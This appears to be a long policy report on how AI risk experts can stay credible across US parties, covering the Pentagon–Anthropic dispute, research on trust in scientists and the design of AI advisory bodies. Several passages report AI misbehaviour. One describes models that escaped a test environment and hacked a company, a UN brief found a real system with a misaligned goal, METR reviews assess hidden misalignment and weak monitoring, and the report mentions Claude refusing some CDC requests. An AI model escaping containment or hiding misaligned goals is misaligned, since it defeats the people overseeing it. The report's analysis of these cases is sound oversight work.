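In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on technology policy. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls it a "woke AI nonprofit" and accuses it of using federal grants to promote left-wing state laws. Cruz's best evidence concerns the group's candor. He says that after Trump took office, it removed a reference to President Biden's order on AI from the title of an old press release about its grants. He also notes that the group called its network of state lawmakers a "neutral facilitator", though members went on to introduce AI bills. In Pielke's terms, Cruz is accusing the group of stealth issue advocacy.

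The Future of Privacy Forum mainly works on privacy and discrimination, not loss of control. But Cruz linked it to an AI "safety" agenda, which he described as a plan to police speech. Experts who study biological weapons or loss of control can reply that they have nothing to do with speech rules, but the word "safety" may already sound partisan to some of Cruz's supporters.

Foreign influence is a newer charge. In a July 21, 2026 letter, Rep. Gooden and five other Republican House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They cited a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute on Chinese and Russian state media, which criticized American AI infrastructure and export controls while their own governments invested heavily in AI. They also named Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China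 who funds left-wing groups.

Gooden and the other members were mainly concerned with opposition to data centers, and named no AI risk researcher. Some of the influence is real, since OpenAI reported Chinese-linked operations aimed at American debates about AI. But a foreign government can repeat an opinion that Americans reached for their own reasons, and the members accept in their letter that many Americans are worried about AI. AI risk experts can also answer that many of them, including Amodei, want stricter controls on chip exports to China. Someone who argues for a joint slowdown with China would find the charge of Chinese influence harder to answer.

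### Hypocrisy

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark.

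Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that take the danger seriously should be among the leaders in developing it. The argument is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic not speeding up the race by joining it, and nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

Hypocrisy hurt pandemic advisors as well. Neil Ferguson, a British epidemiologist whose modeling had helped bring about the lockdown, resigned from SAGE in May 2020 after a woman visited his home in breach of the rules. His resignation mostly ended the problem, which came from one person's conduct. An expert at an AI company can't end it so simply, because critics object to the company's main business.

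### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious government action over AI safety positions has been against a company, Anthropic. U.S. defense agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

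The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump posted that the government would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights, and he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

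Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas for a 2–1 majority, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
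| Unlawful retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

Judge Lin concluded from the government's own behavior that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so their only remaining argument was that the government could not trust a company so critical in the press. Yet days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and right after it, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with the company.

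The appeals court gave more weight to the risk of relying on a supplier that limits how the military uses its product. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

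There is little evidence for the fear of a shutdown. Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't see or control how the Pentagon uses its model, and that the restrictions exist only in the contract. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some CDC requests in 2025, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Hegseth was entitled to buy from someone else, as Lin also said. The dispute is over the punishment that went beyond that, and her reading of the record there is more convincing than the government's.

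On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not decided.

The case shows that AI risk experts have some power when they can set limits on a product, and that using that power can provoke the government, much as Fauci's prominence did. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford two lawsuits, but a single researcher or small nonprofit could not.

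### Threats and violence

There are few documented attacks on AI researchers, but some people have begun to threaten or attack AI executives and offices. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect soon afterward at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies.

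People who threatened Fauci mostly thought he had exaggerated the danger, whereas the man accused of attacking Altman's home apparently feared AI. AI risk experts outside the companies are therefore probably less likely to face violence than health officials were, but more likely to be blamed for it. Opponents of AI regulation can blame anyone who says AI might kill everyone, much as federal health employees blamed Kennedy's false claims after the shooting at the CDC. Experts can reply that an honest warning based on evidence differs from a false claim, but this persuades only people who already find the warning credible.

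Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about harassment the way Nature and Science surveyed pandemic scientists, so there may be more threats than the known cases suggest.

### Two camps that seldom work together

When critics attack one group of AI researchers, others may not defend it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers into AI safety, which covers loss of control and extreme risks, and AI ethics, which covers present harms such as bias. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

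The headline figure of 83.1% needs care because half of these authors had written about both subjects. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with their own side, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. Those percentages combine to exactly 83.1% if the calculation includes only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side. If they left them out, the figure describes fewer than half of the authors and omits the people most likely to connect the camps. The division is still real, because with two groups of this size, random pairing would keep only about half of the collaborations inside a camp.

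Ethics researchers often complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms, while safety researchers often find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. Opponents can quote these complaints, as they could quote the Politico article in 2023. Pandemic scientists also disagreed, but mostly about which policy to adopt against a danger they all recognized.

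The Pentagon case gives some reason for optimism. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Most of them didn't need to agree about AI risk because they were defending the right to criticize the government without punishment.

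## How can an AI expert speak and stay credible to both parties?

AI risk experts have the best chance of keeping both parties' trust if they say plainly which of their statements are research findings and which are personal views on policy. They can still warn loudly and argue for a law. Most of the experiments behind this advice were about climate change or COVID-19. Nobody seems to have repeated them with AI risk experts, so the effects may be larger or smaller for AI.

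### Separating findings from policy

Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, tested this in Germany on three disputes: closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights, and shooting wolves in residential areas. About 2,000 people took part in each experiment. They gave their own views, then read a short news item in which an invented scientist reported a finding and took a side. The researchers randomly varied which side he took and how he argued for it.

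In one version of the school item, a child psychiatrist said that politicians "must now listen to the science and keep schools open throughout." Post and Bienzeisler call this style the "epistocrat". In the "honest broker" version, he reported the same findings and still saw good reasons to keep schools open, but he added that people were getting infected and society should discuss how to weigh the two. He still favors one option, so he is closer to an open issue advocate than to Pielke's honest broker, though he admits that others may weigh things differently.

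In the experiments on flights and wolves, the readers who most opposed the scientist's advice trusted him much more when he spoke as an honest broker, by half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. Readers who already agreed with him trusted him about equally either way.

The results on schools were weaker. The scientist who wanted schools open gained only about a quarter of a standard deviation in trust among his opponents, and lost nearly as much among his supporters. Post and Bienzeisler suggest that a year of heavy news coverage had already settled people's opinions. If so, AI risk experts will gain more by adopting this habit before the parties' positions harden. The experiments measured trust right after people read one article, so they can't show how long the gain lasts.

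### Stating uncertainty in numbers

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range (here 1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

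| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The difference between the figure alone and the figure with a range could be due to chance. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by one point. Across all four experiments, a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The researchers then tested a range on 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment, and it lowered neither kind of trust.

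One of the experiments used immigration figures, which divide the British public. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the range the same way as everyone else. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Other research is less consistent. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* describes the effect of admitting uncertainty as positive on average but negative in some studies.

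An AI risk expert can therefore safely replace "this could possibly happen" with a number and a range. But these figures all described the present or recent past, usually with narrow ranges. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and experts' estimates of its probability range from almost zero to more than 50%. No one has shown that people will still trust an expert who gives a range that wide.

### Arguing for a policy

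In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The post had six versions, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, and the stronger ones recommended specific actions, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

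Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. Kotcher's team concluded that people may object more to a particular policy than to a scientist advocating one. A co-author writes in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation, that conservatives rated Wilson lower whether or not he argued for a policy, so staying silent on policy would not have won them over.

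The experiment tested versions of a single, easily ignored post by an older white man, and none of them was partisan. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned colleagues not to treat the experiment as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

Protesting damages an expert's credibility more than giving lectures and interviews does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to compare a climate scientist who attended rallies with one who gave lectures and interviews. People thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical. In a second study of 636 people, the activist had been arrested for blocking trains. People also rated that scientist as less competent, and they trusted other scientists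 in the same field less. An AI researcher who blocks the door of a company's office may therefore lower trust in colleagues who didn't take part.

Together with the experiment on Nature's endorsement of Biden, this suggests that an expert can support a law without losing much credibility, especially if voters in both parties already like it, but should not endorse a candidate. By that standard, it is safer to argue for independent testing of AI models than for an international treaty.

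### Speakers from the listener's own party

Altenmuller et al. (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, propose that people trust scientists whose politics seem to match their own. If so, conservative scientists should be able to reach conservatives who distrust scientists because they think most are liberal. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) partly supports this. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists, while Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about the same. But across the whole sample, scientists of either party were rated less credible than neutral ones. The penalty was 9% for moderate Republicans and 39% for strong Republicans, compared with 7% for moderate Democrats and 11% for strong Democrats.

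The largest direct test of ways to raise conservatives' trust in scientists had discouraging results. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), Vukašin Gligorić, Gerben van Kleef and Bastiaan Rutjens surveyed 7,800 American adults and tried five approaches. These included showing people conservative scientists and findings that fit conservative beliefs, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. Rutjens says in the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025) that such short interventions do not work and that people need to see what science can do for their own lives.

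Having people read a paragraph in a survey is a weak test of a messenger, though. A conservative engineer who speaks to the same local group every month might do better, but nobody has measured that. For a mixed audience, the seven-country experiment by Flores and colleagues supports using a speaker without a party label.

### Admitting error and disclosing interests

In the experiment by Seyd and colleagues, admitting error raised trust. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (2025) reports five preregistered studies, with 2,034 people, which support the idea that scientists earn more trust when they seem ready to accept that they might be wrong. But these studies measured how people judge scientists in a survey, and a real expert's opponents will quote an admitted mistake for years. Overconfidence followed by a reversal is still worse, as Kreps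 and Kriner found with COVID-19 forecasts, so the simplest protection is to claim less at the start.

The case for disclosing funding and employment is indirect, because Seyd and colleagues tested deference to politicians, not to employers. Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of extinction can help AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Some researchers who work on present harms want AI safety researchers to acknowledge this even if the danger is real.

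An expert at an AI company could disclose a conflict of interest in two sentences: "I work for a company that sells these models, and I own shares in it. The rule I am proposing might help us against smaller competitors." Some listeners will trust the speaker less, but they would probably react worse if they learned of the conflict from an opponent, as happened when Peter Daszak's link to the Wuhan laboratory came out after the Lancet statement.

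### Proposals for keeping the AI debate from polarizing

In a paper at the 2024 AI, ethics and society conference (AIES), Bristow and colleagues also proposed ways to keep AI researchers from splitting into two opposing sides over their disagreements. They begin with a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also worried about AI but thought the letter neglected harm that was already happening.

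Their concern is sorting, in which people's opinions on many separate questions line up into two opposed packages. When that happens, people stereotype each other more easily and fewer people hold views that cross the divide. Bristow and colleagues cite the pandemic and climate change as examples of the damage. They make five proposals:

- **Build institutions that cover both concerns.** A government can make different teams responsible for present harms and future dangers.
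- **Work with people from other camps.** One of their examples is an open letter asking for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models.
- **Test disputed claims where possible.** Researchers can measure whether AI makes biological attacks easier, or whether concern about extinction really takes attention away from bias.
- **Be a "surprising validator".** This is someone who says so publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.
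- **Let the public take part in decisions where appropriate.** Citizens' assemblies on AI are one example.

Being a surprising validator matters most for an individual expert because it doesn't require an institution's permission. A safety researcher might criticize colleagues who dismiss algorithmic bias, and an ethics researcher might say that some recent AI progress is real. According to Bristow and colleagues, surprising validators also counter "pluralistic ignorance", in which people keep quiet because each thinks they are the only one who disagrees with the group.

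A warning should be more persuasive when it comes from someone who wasn't expected to give it. Suppose a listener thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being right. If an activist would repeat it 95% of the time if it were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong, hearing it from the activist should raise the listener's estimate only to 10.5%. If a known skeptic would endorse it 80% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong, the skeptic's endorsement should raise the estimate to about 31%.

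Bristow and colleagues offer examples rather than experiments, and their proposals are mainly about disputes among researchers. A validator can also become less persuasive over time. After someone has agreed with the other side several times, their old allies may see them as part of it, and their next endorsement is no longer surprising.

People across the field have criticized "p(doom)", a researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, as subjective, alarmist and unscientific. This seems to conflict with the advice to use numbers. Experts would probably do best to attach numbers mainly to specific events with dates, and to present any estimate of extinction as one person's judgment in a field that disagrees.

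### Habits with good reasons but little evidence

Some campaigners on AI risk argue that experts should act as professionals, whom audiences listen to for what they know, rather than influencers, whom audiences follow for who they are. A professional who posts about abortion or immigration will put off some of the audience, give opponents a quotation to use against everyone who works on AI risk, and change few minds on the issue. Critics reply that influencers now shape more opinion than professionals do, and that audiences guess an expert's politics anyway.

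The critics are right about reach, but Alabrese and colleagues' results favor the professionals on trust. In a further experiment, Republicans found economists less credible when they posted politically sensitive research that conflicted with Republicans' views, even without a party signal. An AI risk expert who never mentions elections can therefore still lose listeners over a finding. Staying within one's field mostly prevents avoidable losses of trust, and it also answers Cowen's complaint that understanding AI doesn't make someone an expert on jobs or China.

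Experts should not put anything in a private message that they couldn't bear to see published. The Morens case shows what hiding messages can lead to, while Fauci's private email about masks helped him because it matched what he said in public. Colleagues can still disagree in private, but if they have serious doubts about a claim, they should include those doubts when they publish it.

Publishing dated forecasts and scoring them would let skeptics check an expert's record. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An expert who gives an 80% chance to each of five events, four of which happen, scores (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. A good record on small events doesn't prove that the expert is right about a catastrophe,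 but it gives skeptics some reason to listen.

If several experts shared the public roles, opponents would find it harder to discredit the whole field by attacking one person, as they tried to do with Fauci. One researcher could present test results and another could argue for legislation, so listeners would know which job each was doing. More speakers will contradict each other more often, but that does less harm if they have already told the public that experts disagree.

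### One warning in four parts

Suppose an expert says on television, "AI is already out of control, and it will kill us all unless Congress acts. The science is clear." A viewer who dislikes the call for Congress to act has to reject the whole statement. The table separates it into four parts, using the Hugging Face break-in as the observed result. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

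| Part | What the expert could say instead | What a Republican critic could accept | What a Democratic critic could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | "In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. It had reduced their safeguards, but nobody told them to attack." | All of it, since the company itself disclosed it | All of it |
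| Inference | "Models can pursue a goal in harmful ways that nobody intended. I think this will be harder to stop as they become more capable." | The first sentence, while expecting companies to fix the problem themselves | Both sentences, while thinking that present harms matter more |
| Forecast | "I see a 60% chance that a company will confirm another such break-in by the end of 2027, and a 5% chance that AI kills most people by 2050. Other experts' estimates for 2050 are much higher or much lower." | The 2027 forecast as a fair test, but probably not the 5% | The 2027 forecast, but perhaps not the 5%, which could sound like advertising for powerful products |
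| Recommendation | "I want Congress to require independent tests before release. I would accept slower progress to reduce a small chance of disaster, but someone more worried about China might not." | Testing, if it doesn't cost the country its lead | Testing, if AI companies don't write the rules |

Recommending tests for new AI models involves a value judgment that is easy to miss. Suppose the tests would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4% and delay every new model by two months. AI research can help estimate both effects, but it can't settle whether the reduction in risk is worth the delay.

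These two critics are sketches based on the parties' poll answers. Real critics will vary, and some people will call even the observed result a hoax. But a critic can now reject the 5% and still support the tests, or accept that the break-in happened and still oppose any new law. Post and Bienzeisler's results suggest that trust in the speaker would rise most among the people who most oppose the recommendation.

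### Does restraint understate the danger?

Careful wording may fail to alarm people who ought to be alarmed. Many listeners will hear "a 5% chance" as "probably fine", and a journalist may quote only the mildest sentence. Opponents may be less careful. SAGE's slowness to consider a lockdown shows how much harm restraint can do.

Some evidence supports this objection. Post and Bienzeisler cite a study of COVID-19 vaccines in which openness about side effects and missing long-term data raised trust in the authorities but made people less willing to be vaccinated. In their own study, they did not measure whether readers came to support the scientist's policy, and they accept that the epistocrat might be more persuasive. Thürmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which college students worried more about climate change after reading about a scientist who protested, and more still if the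 scientist had been arrested. The students were mostly left-leaning, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who start out opposed.

An expert can separate the parts of a warning without softening any of them. For example, an expert can say, "I think there is a 5% chance that this technology kills most people alive. I would never board a plane with odds like that, and I want Congress to act this year." That statement is alarming, but it still presents the estimate and the demand as the expert's own. SAGE's members left out an option because they guessed it would be politically unacceptable, whereas an expert who follows this advice would describe the option and let politicians reject it.

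More dramatic behavior doesn't reliably persuade people. In Thürmer and colleagues' first study, the scientist who attended rallies was no more persuasive than the one who gave lectures. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested whether protest would reduce support for oil and gas drilling among 2,856 Americans. They expected it to, but support did not fall, whether a scientist endorsed the protest or joined it.

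The reply is convincing about wording, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between trust and persuasion that the vaccine study found. That trade-off matters more the longer an expert needs the audience to listen. Someone warning of a flood tonight can reasonably put persuasion ahead of trust. AI risk experts will probably need to persuade legislators of both parties over several years, and people who felt pushed the first time may not listen to the next warning.

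## How should an advisory body on AI risk be designed?

An advisory body on AI risk needs members whom no single politician can replace, quick publication, and a legal right to see evidence that AI companies hold. Five official bodies already do some of this work, but none has all three features.

### The bodies that exist

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. It also pays for the report's staff, who work at the AI Security Institute. About 30 countries name experts to comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the text. They review published research on what general-purpose AI can do and what harm it might cause, but make no policy recommendations. Full reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The United States backed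 the first but declined to back the second.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN provides the panel's staff, and members serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general picked 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2 for terms that end in February 2029, a United Nations meeting record shows. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday quotes an American diplomat who called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". Two of the 40 nominees were American, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

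The UN panel must publish a report every year. Its preliminary report in July 2026 covered seven subjects, from security to child safety. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026) summarizes the panel's September brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel found that a real system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about one is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

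The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of the U.S. Commerce Department, and Congress funds it. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, made it the industry's main point of contact with the government, and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and publishes some of the results.

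The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British science ministry and began with £100 million of public money. Its staff publish research and test frontier models, which companies share voluntarily. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they also told it to stop working on bias and freedom of speech.

The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects and pays them. Members must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. They advise the Commission's AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model without being asked. The Commission can then demand documents from the company, test the model and impose fines.

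### How they compare with the pandemic's committees

The table applies the eight choices that shaped SAGE and ACIP to advisory bodies on AI risk. "Good" means a politician or company would find it hard to abuse the arrangement unnoticed, and "poor" means it would be easy.

| Choice | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
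| Who frames the question | Good: agreed scope, and the chair controls the text | Good: broad scope, and the panel issues its own briefs | Poor: the Commerce Department | Fair: ministers set the mission, staff choose tests | Good: can send alerts unasked |
| Who appoints and removes | Fair: Britain chose the chair | Good: the General Assembly, for three years | Poor: the Commerce Department | Fair: civil servants, but ministers can redirect them | Fair: the Commission, which also receives the advice |
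| Fields | Fair: mostly AI researchers | Good: mixed, with a journalist as co-chair | Fair: computing, standards, security | Fair: computing, security, biology | Fair: AI specialists |
| Others in the room | Fair: governments and companies comment on drafts | Fair: some members come from governments and companies | Poor: also the industry's contact point | Fair: private dealings with companies | Fair: Commission officials |
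| Publication | Good: everything, yearly | Good: annual report and briefs | Poor: only the tests it selects | Fair: many reports, but not every test | Fair: members' interests, but not all advice |
| Dissent | Fair: the text describes disagreements | Poor: no right to a written dissent | Poor: none | Poor: none | Poor: no right to a written dissent |
| Recommends or lays out options | Good: no recommendations | Good: no recommendations | Fair: voluntary guidance | Fair: some private advice to ministers | Good: the Commission decides |
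| Who speaks in public | Fair: mainly the chair | Good: two co-chairs | Poor: political appointees | Fair: staff and ministers | Fair: mainly the Commission |

The most common weakness is the handling of dissent. None of the five gives members a right to publish a signed minority opinion. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a single agreed text has to use vague words or give a range too wide to be useful.

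CAISI has the weakest protection against politicians. One cabinet secretary changed its name and purpose in a day. The balance rule that helped a judge restrain Kennedy's vaccine committee doesn't cover CAISI, because the rule applies to committees of outsiders and CAISI is an office of government employees. Three bills in Congress would create a new regulator in the same department, and that regulator could have the same weakness unless the law protects its staff.

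The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel also rely heavily on Bengio, who chairs the first and co-chairs the second with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. His scientific standing is a good reason to choose him, but he acts as both an issue advocate and a science arbiter. An opponent could damage both bodies by attacking him alone, as happened with Fauci, so both would be safer with more public speakers.

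Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments will use only assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from politics to be credible. The UN panel has a good claim to both political relevance and scientific credibility in most of the world, but most frontier AI companies are in the United States, which voted against it. The panel also works mainly from published research, which leaves out much of the evidence on frontier models.

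### Evidence inside the companies

Pandemic advisors could use hospital records and death certificates, but only an AI company knows how its models behaved during training, what its staff use them for, or how often its monitoring missed something. The best-documented attempts by outsiders to assess such evidence come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Its reasons were that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment.

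Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, as Anthropic reported, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited abilities will stop keeping the risk low as the models improve.

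METR based its review of Anthropic's report on the internal version alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing. Even so, the public can't check an important part of METR's reasoning, because examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

By then the terms for future work had changed. On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators had moved in and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic could still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

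METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

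Anthropic could have vetoed the first review, but it was published uncut. The second review, which Anthropic could not veto, was published without most of its best evidence. The second team had seen far more, so it had more to withhold. Deeper access improves reviewers' judgment, but it can leave the public taking more of their conclusions on trust.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that reviews of AI risk should show the evidence behind their verdicts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she argues that they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions, and that if a review contains only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra adds that rival companies learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents,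 so secrecy also slows the development of common standards.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic replies, also reasonably, that some of its safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The first concern justifies secrecy about, for example, how to get around a safeguard. The second is harder to accept from a company that warns about catastrophe, although details that speed up competitors could also make the AI race more dangerous. A company shouldn't be the only judge of which reason applies.

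### Experts with ties to the industry

Most people who can judge a frontier model have worked for an AI company, taken money from one, or relied on a donor with a stake in the subject. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

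METR's record doesn't settle whether it is captured. In May METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A captured reviewer would probably not have published either finding. But METR agreed in both of its autumn reviews of the August report that the risk was low, as we would expect from either a fair reviewer of a low-risk company or a reviewer reluctant to upset its friends.

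Gyges is right about authority. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors the way an AI company can remove its evaluators. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. That rule is useful, but it doesn't cover friendships, former employers or hopes of a future job.

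International bodies have the same problem. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation, reports that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A link to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and the panel's brief on Hugging Face was not favorable to OpenAI. The panel still lost credibility, because the UN acknowledged the conflicts only after a journalist had published them.

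It would be better to limit the number of members with ties to AI companies than to ban them all. Members would disclose their ties before appointment and sit out decisions about companies they have ties to. A complete ban would remove most of the expertise, and Kennedy's vaccine panel showed that an underqualified committee damages confidence. The remaining seats could go to people who have judged dangerous technology in other fields. The UN panel's brief names aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields where people learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reports and independent scrutiny. An aviation investigator may not know how to train a model, but can recognize when a safety argument depends on a test that nobody ran.

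### Whom Americans would trust

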